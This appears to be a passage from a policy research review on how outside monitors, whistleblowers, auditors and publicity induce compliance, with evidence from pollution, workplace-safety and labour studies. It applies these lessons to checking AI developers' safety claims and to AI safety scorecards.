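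The phone messages prompted complaints to the authorities, which nobody had planned. In the village of Kashekyera, residents were expecting goats, but a subcounty chief offered them cash worth less than the budget in their messages. Some of them complained to the park, which told them to write to the district administrator and copy the park. The administrator took the chief to the village, where residents pointed him out and described what he had done. He was eventually suspended for several months and transferred. In Kahurire, a chief told residents to expect 15 million Ugandan shillings when the messages had promised 23 million. The administrator fired him, and the village got its funding. A third complaint, about an advance payment to a contractor who had not built a promised tourism centre, led to an audit, but the contractor fled and the centre remained unbuilt.

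The certified reports had contained similar bad news about all three projects. The administrators ignored a problem when it appeared in a table, but acted on it when a group of named villagers complained with the park authority watching. These villagers weren't chosen at random and may simply have had the clearest grievances. Still, the contrast suggests that the anonymity that protected residents who answered by phone also made their answers easier to dismiss.

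### Combining citizens and auditors

*Combining Top-down and Bottom-up Accountability* (Serra, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment on whether citizen reporting adds anything to a weak audit. Participants playing public officials could ask for bribes under one of three systems: no monitoring, audits that led to punishment with a low probability, or citizen reports that led to punishment with the same low probability. Citizen reporting was highly effective at reducing demands for bribes, whereas audits alone may prove ineffective, especially where institutions are weak.

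The expected penalty cannot explain this. Suppose an audit catches an official 4% of the time. If citizens report half of all demands and 4% of reports lead to punishment, the risk under the combined system is only 2%. The officials must have been reacting to something else, perhaps the disapproval of the person they had tried to exploit, or they may have overestimated the risk. Officials who regularly take bribes may be less sensitive to disapproval or to the perceived risk.

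India has combined citizens and officials on a much larger scale through social audits, which are provided for in the law that guarantees paid work to rural households. Residents help check official records and hear the findings at a public meeting. Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, used reports from these audits in the state of Andhra Pradesh. They found signs that the audits were good at detecting irregularities, but repeated audits did not deter people from committing them. Irregularities involving materials, in which workers had less of a personal stake, became more common. Similarly, villagers on the Javanese road projects protected their wages but not the gravel.

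These figures count the irregularities that auditors found, so they could stay level or rise while theft fell if the auditors were getting better at finding them. Afridi and Iversen still draw the plausible lesson that someone must be responsible for following up each finding by a deadline and for punishing offenders. In *Efficacy of Top down audits and Community Monitoring*, Afridi, Dhillon and colleagues survey the wider research and similarly find that audits that lead to legal punishment work better than those that leave punishment to voters, who may never hear the results.

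It is still unclear whether social audits and official audits replace or reinforce each other. Official audits could crowd out volunteers, as they may have done in Java, or the two could reinforce each other if citizens find breaches and officials punish them. GI-ACE's *Are top-down audits complements or substitutes to social audits?* describes a project by the economist Amrita Dhillon that compares India's employment programme, where most of the money goes on wages, with its rural roads programme, where checking the work takes expertise. Social audits seem likely to suit the first and expert audits the second, but Dhillon notes that there is little rigorous evidence on how the different levels of monitoring affect the two programmes.

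### When a complaint is likely to work

The Chinese and Ugandan experiments suggest four conditions under which people without powers can get an authority to act.

| Complaint | Could the authority verify the breach? | Did it name an authority that could act? | Who could see it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public post, China | Yes, from official readings | Yes | Anyone | 62% fewer violations |
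| Private complaint, China | Yes, from official readings | Yes, unless it went only to the plant | Only the recipient | About 25% fewer violations |
| Certified report, Uganda | With some effort, by visiting the village | Yes | The park and the district | No improvement |
| Direct complaint, Uganda | Yes, by comparing the promise with the offer | Yes | The park, the district and the villagers | Action in all three known cases |

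The fourth condition is that the authority must face consequences for inaction. The table omits it because nobody measured it directly, but it best explains why the certified reports failed. The reports went to a named official with the power to act, and another official knew about them, yet the administrators could set them aside without consequences. Public visibility has the strongest support of the four conditions, because the Chinese researchers varied it by lottery and it made a clear difference. Their lotteries also produced evidence relevant to two of the other conditions, but it did not support them. Private complaints worked no better when they went to the bureau than when they went only to the plant, and threats to go to higher officials or newspapers did not measurably increase the bureaus' efforts. The evidence for the other three conditions therefore comes mostly from comparisons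 between very different places.

Outside monitors can help meet the first three conditions by picking breaches that are easy to verify, addressing the complaint to a particular office and publishing it. They have much less control over the fourth. People who complain to California's authorities about an AI developer, for example, can name an office with legal powers, but they also need someone, such as a legislator, a court or a persistent journalist, to make it awkward for that office to do nothing.

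## Studies of company compliance: publicity and paid auditors

The Chinese volunteers complained to officials about plants whose emissions were already public. US regulators have sometimes just published information about companies' conduct and left investors, neighbours and workers to react. Companies did respond, but the clearest evidence comes from a programme that publicised fines, so it is weak evidence about the effect of publicity without penalties. Auditors can be unreliable even when they have a right to enter the site. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors who worked for the plants they inspected routinely reported that polluting plants were clean.

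### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, US law has required many industrial plants to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). The inventory does not limit what a plant may release. However, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, the agency can take action against plants that fail to meet the reporting requirements.

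The first figures, published in June 1989, gave investors new information. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that the shares of reporting companies did worse than market movements would predict. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

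In the deterrence condition, a fall in the share price is part of R, the loss from publicity alone. But investors do not react consistently. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* compares three highly polluting industries. Investors rewarded electric utilities for cutting emissions but did not penalise them for increases. They penalised chemical companies for increases but did not reward cuts. The study detected no reaction in the third industry.

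Reported releases fell by 43% in the inventory's first eleven years, but it is unclear how much of that the inventory caused. The reporting rule applied nationwide, so there was no control group, and other pollution rules changed over the same period. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, notes that the existing evidence consisted mainly of share-price studies. A fall in share prices shows that investors learned something, but the companies whose shares fell may also have been those that could cut releases most cheaply or had the most trouble with regulators, and either could explain any cuts they made.

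The plants also supply their own figures, many of which are estimates. The US National Academies describe one method, in which a plant subtracts the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. Suppose a plant buys 1,000 tonnes, of which 990 end up in its products and 10 are released. If it overestimates the amount in its products by 1%, it will report almost no release.

Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported air emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors. Where plants reported large reductions, the monitors did not always show similar ones. This is reason to suspect dishonesty but doesn't prove it, because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources.

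Another test uses Benford's law, a pattern in many large data sets where about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9. Invented numbers often break the pattern. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied this test to reports of lead emissions and found that they had become more accurate. But the test cannot detect every kind of misreporting. If every plant reported exactly half its true emissions, the numbers would still fit the pattern.

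### Press releases about fines

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US, and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers could not plan around it.

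Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a substitute for a lottery, because an employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty but is more likely to appear in the local paper. Johnson then compared later inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres of the penalized employers. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near employers just above the cutoff than near those just below it.

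The offices did not follow the rule perfectly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. The effect of an actual press release was therefore larger:

0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Inspectors otherwise found about 2.3 violations, so this is a cut of 73%. But the estimate is imprecise. The figures in Johnson's appendix are compatible with anything from 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end exceeds the 2.3 that could have been prevented. The average effect across the wider area within 50 kilometres was smaller, at about 0.7 fewer violations.

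*Regulation by Shaming* (2020), an article in the trade magazine *Safety+Health* about Johnson's study, includes the objection that the effect may be short-lived. The study's estimates do not show the effect fading within three years. The difference at the cutoff was 0.42 violations in the first six months and 0.50 in the third year.

A more serious difficulty is that OSHA learns about violations only where it inspects. Accidents and complaints prompt many inspections, so if a press release makes the most dangerous workplaces safer, OSHA may inspect fewer of them, which would change the sample. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties fell by about as much as across all inspections, although this result was significant only at the 10% level.

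Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave what it called a conservative estimate of 40 or more. Both figures depend on how much an inspection improves compliance, and the draft cites estimates that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%. A press release has such a large effect because it reaches many employers at once. According to Johnson's 2022 slides, employers within 50 kilometres improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. But press releases cannot replace inspections, because OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector has found violations.

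Johnson argues that employers responded because they feared pressure from their workers. Bad publicity about safety gives workers an argument for better conditions, and strong unions help them use it. In counties where unions were common, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres, but it had no measurable effect where unions were rare. Johnson found the same pattern when comparing states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. Union strength was not randomly assigned, so other differences between these places may explain the pattern.

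Every press release in the study also reported a large penalty. Employers just below the cutoff paid nearly as much, so Johnson's comparison measures the effect of publicity added to a fine. A manager who read about a neighbour's fine may have feared an inspection as well as angry workers. Violations fell for other safety standards as well as those the fined employer had broken, so employers were not simply fixing whatever had been in the news. The Chinese complaints could also lead to penalties, whereas the Toxics Release Inventory imposed none for the toxic releases it published. An outsider who exposes an AI developer's false safety claim will often have a damaging fact to publish but no fine to report, which is closer to the inventory's situation.

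### When plants choose their own auditors

Gujarat's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered the most polluting ones to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these audits were honest and whether different incentives would improve them.

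The rules for auditors were strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, had to visit each plant in three seasons, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

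The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put about half of them in a new system, in which the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

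Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A dishonest auditor would be likely to invent readings in this range, because a plant just under the limit attracts less attention than one that seems suspiciously clean.

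| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system but did not stop. Auditors still reported far more plants just under the particulate limit than the colleges did.

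An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants in the new system had also reduced their pollution, mainly water pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group contributed to this result, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations and their other readings were also high.

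The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The regulator's penalties help explain this. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases when inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits raised p, the chance of exposure, for every plant, but only the dirtiest plants had much reason to fear the penalty, qF, and they were the ones that cleaned up.

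Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, though the cost figure excludes some of what plants spent on reducing pollution. In January 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that adopted random assignment, independent payment and random checks, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre IGC.

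### How the plants had captured their auditors

The plants controlled the process that was supposed to check them, much as the neighbourhood heads in Java did when they handed out comment forms. They didn't need to bribe anyone. About 44% of the colleges' readings under the old system were over the limit, so many potential clients would have avoided an auditor known for honesty. An auditor could win their business by being known for leniency, and also save the cost of taking measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, which left auditors with little to fear from lying.

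Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The difference within the same firms also rules out the explanation that higher pay let auditors do better work at all their plants.

It is harder to say which part of the new system made the difference, because every plant in it got the whole package.

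| Part of the new system | How it could improve reports | Evidence for its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants cannot shop for a lenient auditor | None |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | The fee covers proper measurements and does not depend on the result | None |
| Repeat readings by colleges | Auditors risk losing work if their figures are wrong | Tentative: auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after colleges had recently checked one of their clients |
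| Bonus for accuracy | Auditors earn more by reporting correctly | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began |

The evidence for the bonus is only suggestive, because it was not introduced at random and something else may have changed at the start of the second year. The parts probably also depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, the risk of being caught by repeat readings would have to outweigh the business an auditor gains by being lenient. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

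The colleges could not punish the plants or the auditors. They measured pollution and reported what they found, as an outside monitor might, but the regulator's scheme gave them access to the plants. Their work suggests that monitors without enforcement powers could be useful for checking auditors. Proposals for auditing AI developers also have to settle who selects the auditor and who pays.

### What companies do when outsiders watch one measure

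A company can respond to a published measure by improving its performance on it, by shifting its efforts towards what it covers, or by misreporting it. A US programme that began in 2010 and requires large emitters to report their greenhouse gases led to the first two responses. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) examines its effect on power plants. The programme covered plants that emitted more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. Smaller plants were exempt, although some data on them were available elsewhere in a less convenient form.

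According to NBER's summary of the study, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), the covered plants cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7% and were 55% more likely than other plants to switch to cleaner fuels. The cut was 10% at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which suggests that shareholders were one source of pressure.

However, companies that owned both kinds of plant appear to have shifted production to the exempt ones, where emission rates rose by 25% to 56%. The exempt plants were smaller, so these percentages cannot be compared directly with the 7% cut. In the later journal version of the study, Yang and colleagues report that the reduction no longer holds for companies as a whole, so looking only at the covered plants would have made the programme seem successful.

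US nursing homes have underreported serious falls. A government website publishes how often residents of each home have falls that cause major injuries, based on the homes' own reports. For *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked those reports against hospital claims. The claims showed 42,864 falls in the year to June 2023 that had put residents in hospital with major injuries (HHS OIG 2026). The homes had left out 43% of them, or about 18,400.

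The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported these falls. Suppose one home has 10 serious falls and reports 9, while another of the same size has 12 and reports 4. The second home is more dangerous, but its published fall rate is less than half the first home's, so a family that relies on the website will choose it. The inspector general could detect the omissions because hospitals had billed the government separately for treating the same residents. When an AI developer reports on its own internal tests, there is often no second set of records to check the report against.

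## Studies of employees as monitors

Employees who saw what happened may be the only check on an organisation's reports when no second set of records exists. They often learn of misconduct through their normal work, which takes little extra effort, but reporting it can end their careers. Most research on employees is therefore about how to get them to report what they already know.

### Who exposed corporate frauds

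*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) contains the best-known count. It began with 2,171 lawsuits by shareholders of US companies between 1996 and 2004. Keeping only cases against large companies, and dropping those that a court had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. The companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so most of these remain allegations.

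For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who first revealed the problem. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the famous insider.

In 64 cases the company revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, exposed 7%, although both had access to records that outsiders lacked. Employees, journalists, financial analysts and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), none of whom could punish a company, together exposed nearly 60%. The true share for employees may be higher, since some may have secretly tipped off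 journalists.

These percentages leave out frauds that nobody exposed and those that a board stopped quietly, so they do not show how often employees speak up. The 17% represents fewer than 30 cases, which would be a poor record if employees had known about 300 other frauds and kept quiet. Dyck and colleagues also say that their data cannot show how much fraud any kind of monitor prevents.

### The price of speaking and the effect of rewards

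More than a third of the employees who exposed a fraud hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many had to change industries, and some moved away to escape harassment. The lawyer for one whistleblower at Xerox said his client would never get another job in corporate America. Presumably these people spoke up because they expected to suffer less, or gain more, than colleagues who stayed silent. If so, the typical employee would suffer even more for speaking up than these cases suggest.

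Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around the time it came to light, compared with about 15% of auditors when someone else revealed their client's fraud. The Gujarati auditors were in a similar position, because they had to please the plants that hired them. By contrast, 18% of journalists who broke a story about a fraud had moved to a better job within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues, although the study includes only 17 such journalists.

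Money seems to make employees more willing to report wrongdoing. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such frauds are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds they studied but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after they accounted for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Health care may differ in other ways, though, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that the reward explains the difference.

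Two of the employees had already received rewards of $35 million each and a third had received $70 million, though such cases can take as long as ten years. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the prospect of a reward encouraged baseless accusations, because a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits failed in health care than elsewhere. This is an indirect test, since an employee's false complaint would not appear in their data unless shareholders also sued.

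They recommend extending rewards to other corporate frauds, as the US tax authority had recently done for tax evasion. The False Claims Act itself would rarely help someone who exposes an AI developer's false safety claim, because the government would have no money to recover and share unless it had paid for something in reliance on that claim.

### Why a busy hotline can be a good sign

Many employees first take a problem to their own company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total, according to *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a guide from the anti-corruption research centre U4.

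As with other complaint counts, more reports do not necessarily mean more breaches. Where staff trust the hotline, managers can hear about problems early and fix them before anybody sues. Few reports may mean only that employees do not know about the hotline or are afraid to use it. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotline systems, Stubben and Welch describe executives whose goal was zero reports. They point out that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling anyone the hotline exists.

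However, companies with busier hotlines also tended to be older and more profitable. Good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, in which case adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little. An experiment in Bangladesh provides stronger evidence that reports can increase while conditions improve, and also suggests that management quality matters.

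### Safety committees with foreign buyers behind them

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee must meet and assess risks at least once a quarter, help investigate accidents, and recommend improvements to the employer. It can appeal to the labour inspectorate but cannot order the employer to do anything. Factory owners resisted the law, and the government did little to enforce it.

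A group of 29 North American clothing companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target, decided to enforce it themselves. Their organisation, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, could not fine factories, but it could suspend them from supplying any of its members. It suspended 179 factories over about five years, from a supplier base of 600 to 700, so the threat of suspension was credible.

*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) tested the effect of this pressure in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. All but one of the factories already had a committee, at least on paper. A lottery assigned 41 factories to start the Alliance's programme immediately and 43 to wait until the study ended. In each factory in the programme, four committee members received two days of training, and the committee wrote a plan for meeting its legal duties. For six months, the factory had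 to send proof of each activity within days, and the Alliance checked by phone, email and site visits. Factories that repeatedly failed to send proof moved closer to suspension.

Boudreau's team visited each factory before the programme, about five months later, and again after about ten months, by which time the intensive checks had ended. Four factories dropped out. At the second visit, 56% of the committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Committees in the programme also met about 50% more often.

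Safety improved slightly. The factories in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than the other factories on a checklist of physical conditions, such as whether machines had guards and workers wore protective equipment. They made no more progress than the others on building repairs, many of which were expensive. Boudreau found no significant harm to wages, employment or productivity.

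The injury figures show why complaint counts can mislead. The share of workers who visited the factory clinic on a given day fell by about 15%, though this is significant only at the 10% level. Injuries recorded in the official registers rose by 25%, which could easily be due to chance. The rise came entirely from minor injuries, which are the easiest for a factory to leave out of the register. Someone who saw only the registers might have concluded that the committees made the factories more dangerous, but the checklist and the clinic records suggest the opposite.

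The programme worked mainly in factories that were already better managed. Boudreau identified these by how often managers met with workers to discuss production. Compliance with the committee law rose by 0.36 standard deviations in those factories and by a statistically insignificant 0.08 in the rest. In the worse-managed factories, workers' job satisfaction fell at first. Boudreau suggests that workers may conclude their employer is unwilling to listen when a committee changes nothing, but the data cannot confirm this.

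Even with the threat of suspension, the Alliance was often misled. At the second visit, the committees in 13 of the 36 participating factories had not done a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed that they had. Boudreau's team concluded that a couple of factories had falsified the paperwork and that in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. At the first visit, workers' representatives in 10% of factories reported that managers had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's work, and one factory's committee consisted entirely of managers.

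After the intensive checks ended, the treated factories stayed about as far ahead of the control factories in compliance as before. Their lead in safety fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the control factories had also improved. The control factories knew they would join the programme later, and some may have started to prepare.

Both groups began with committees, so the experiment measures the effect of adding outside pressure. Without that pressure, few committees did their job. The training might explain part of the difference, but Boudreau looked for signs of this and found none. The committees seem to have helped mostly by passing on information, as there was little evidence that workers gained bargaining power.

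### A survey that protects each answer

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tried to make it safer for individual workers to speak up. They worked with a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. Interviewers from an outside research institute phoned 2,245 workers from two of the manufacturer's factories, outside working hours, and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

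The interviewers used one of two methods, chosen at random for each worker. Some workers answered yes or no directly. For the others, the survey system kept every "yes" but changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes", which the interviewers explained beforehand. If the records leaked, a worker marked "yes" could plausibly say that the system had changed the answer. This method applies an idea from Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of whistleblowing, in which visiting some workplaces without a complaint hides which workplaces had one.

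Suppose an outside group uses the same method to ask 100 employees of an AI developer whether they know of a promised safety test that nobody ran. Ten of them do and say so. The other 90 say no, and the system changes 18 of those answers, so the records show 28 "yes" answers. The group knows that the system changes 20% of "no" answers, and can work backwards:

Share who really said yes = (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 10%

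An employer who punished everyone marked "yes" would be wrong about 64% of the time, because only 10 of the 28 "yes" answers are real. If only two employees had really said yes, the employer would be wrong about 91% of the time, so the protection is strongest when few employees report.

Changing answers at random makes the result less precise. If the system decides separately for each "no" whether to change it, it will not always change exactly 18 of them, and the estimate of 10% will typically be off by nearly 5 percentage points. The researchers reduced this error by choosing in advance which two in every ten answers the system would record as "yes", whatever the worker said. With 100 employees, that cuts the typical error to about 1.5 points.

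In an older version of this method, the respondent privately rolls a die and must say "yes" if it lands on certain numbers. Nervous people often disobey and say "no", which makes the estimate less accurate and leaves those who say "yes" less protected. Having the system change the answers avoids this problem, but respondents have to trust that it works as described.

The protection greatly increased reporting. The table compares what each way of asking revealed with what the company would have learned through its own channels, estimated from how many harassed workers said they had used those channels.

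| Share of workers | Company's own channels | Asked directly | Asked with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The company's own channels would have picked up only about a quarter of the sexual harassment and about a sixth of the physical harassment that workers reported under protection. Two other ways of reassuring workers, friendly conversation before the questions and leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, had no significant effect.

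Confusion does not seem to explain the result. About 9% of the protected workers got at least one question about how the method worked wrong, but the effect remained large when the researchers counted all of them as having said "no". The explanation of the method also did not simply make people more trusting, because the two groups gave similar answers when interviewers then asked everyone an unprotected question about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave.

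Boudreau and colleagues also conclude that victims are often isolated, so a company that waits for a second complaint before acting will miss most cases. They estimate that a team with at least one report of sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of a second. But they had protected answers from only about seven workers per team, while the teams averaged about 53. At a rate of 7.7%, a team of 53 would include about four workers willing to report sexual harassment under protection. The apparent isolation may therefore come mostly from the small samples. Acting on the first complaint could still be sound advice if hardly anyone will report without protection.

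The method has two weaknesses for monitoring. It keeps workers' actual answers out of the company's records, but the interviewer still hears them, so the method depends on who conducts the interviews. It also protects people who make false accusations, and the researchers assume that nobody made one. The experiment measured how much harassment workers reported, not whether the company then reduced it.

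### What protection, rewards, anonymity and backing can do

None of these measures lets an employee punish an employer. In the deterrence condition, protection, rewards and anonymity mostly raise the chance of exposure by making it safer or more worthwhile to speak up. Outside backing can also increase what the organisation stands to lose.

The evidence for legal protection is the weakest. In 2002, after Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened the rules against firing whistleblowers and required listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about their accounts. The share of exposed frauds that employees revealed then fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had helped. But the act also changed auditors' incentives, and their share rose from 6% to 24%, leaving less for everyone else. Excluding the frauds that auditors exposed, the employees'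 share fell only from about 19% to 17%. The protection may have made no difference, but these figures are a poor test of it. There are still good reasons to doubt that it would be enough, since a law that saves someone's job cannot make colleagues friendly or guarantee a promotion, and it helps little if the company goes bankrupt.

A reward can make up for such losses, but the rewards in this research depended on enforcement, because employees received a share of what the government recovered. Someone who sues under the False Claims Act is closer to an enforcer than any other monitor in these studies, although a court still decides the case. A charity could pay employees for evidence about AI developers without waiting for a court, but it would have to judge whether the evidence was true itself.

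Anonymity needs no official support, but it can make a report harder to act on and easier to dismiss, as may have happened with the Ugandan park reports. A company that uses the protected survey cannot fairly discipline a supervisor over a single "yes", because the system may have produced that answer. The company can learn how common a problem is and where to look, but somebody then has to investigate by other means. The survey is therefore better suited to harassment, where the number of victims matters, than to a skipped safety test, where one document might be enough to establish what happened.

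Outside backing had the clearest effect on conduct, although the improvement in safety was small. The clothing companies had no legal authority over the factories, but they could take their business elsewhere. This threat was serious because 29 companies acted together, so a factory that lost one would lose them all. A group of large customers could likewise refuse to buy from an AI developer unless a staff committee had access to its test results. A single customer making the same demand would have much less influence if the developer had many others.

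## Case evidence on outside groups that check AI developers

Few outsiders who check AI developers are large customers that could take their business elsewhere. Some publish scorecards that compare companies, and others look for releases that break a particular promise and complain publicly. Scores have not clearly improved between editions, and complaints have rarely led to a correction. The clearest case of a company changing course came when officials with legal power over it were already involved.

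### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest scorecard. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and its largest donation came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. FLI's staff collected company documents, research, news reports and answers to a survey. Seven outside experts read this evidence and graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI then averaged the grades within each area and across the six areas.

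| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score (an A is 4.0) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

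Of the eight companies in both editions, one received a higher grade and four received lower ones, but the letter grades make some of the changes look larger than they were. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02, and Meta reached a D+ by the same margin. xAI and DeepSeek fell further, since a D requires at least 1.0.

FLI also changed the test slightly, adding two indicators to the area on current harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use. If those lowered a company by a full grade in that area, its overall score would drop by a sixth of a point (0.17), even if the company had changed nothing since the winter. That could explain OpenAI's lower grade, but not xAI's or DeepSeek's.

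The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also give evidence on practices that companies rarely disclose, such as how they treat whistleblowers. xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell. Not answering may have lowered the grade, or xAI may have had little to report.

Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. FLI organised that call, so companies score better on this indicator if they agree with the index's publisher. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies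 that release their models openly for others to adapt. These are reasons to read the grades with care. However, the panel ranked OpenAI second even though its members included the president of Encode, a campaign group that has clashed with the company.

A bigger limitation is that FLI cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A developer that falsely reported an excellent test would get a good grade for it.

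*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored the 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

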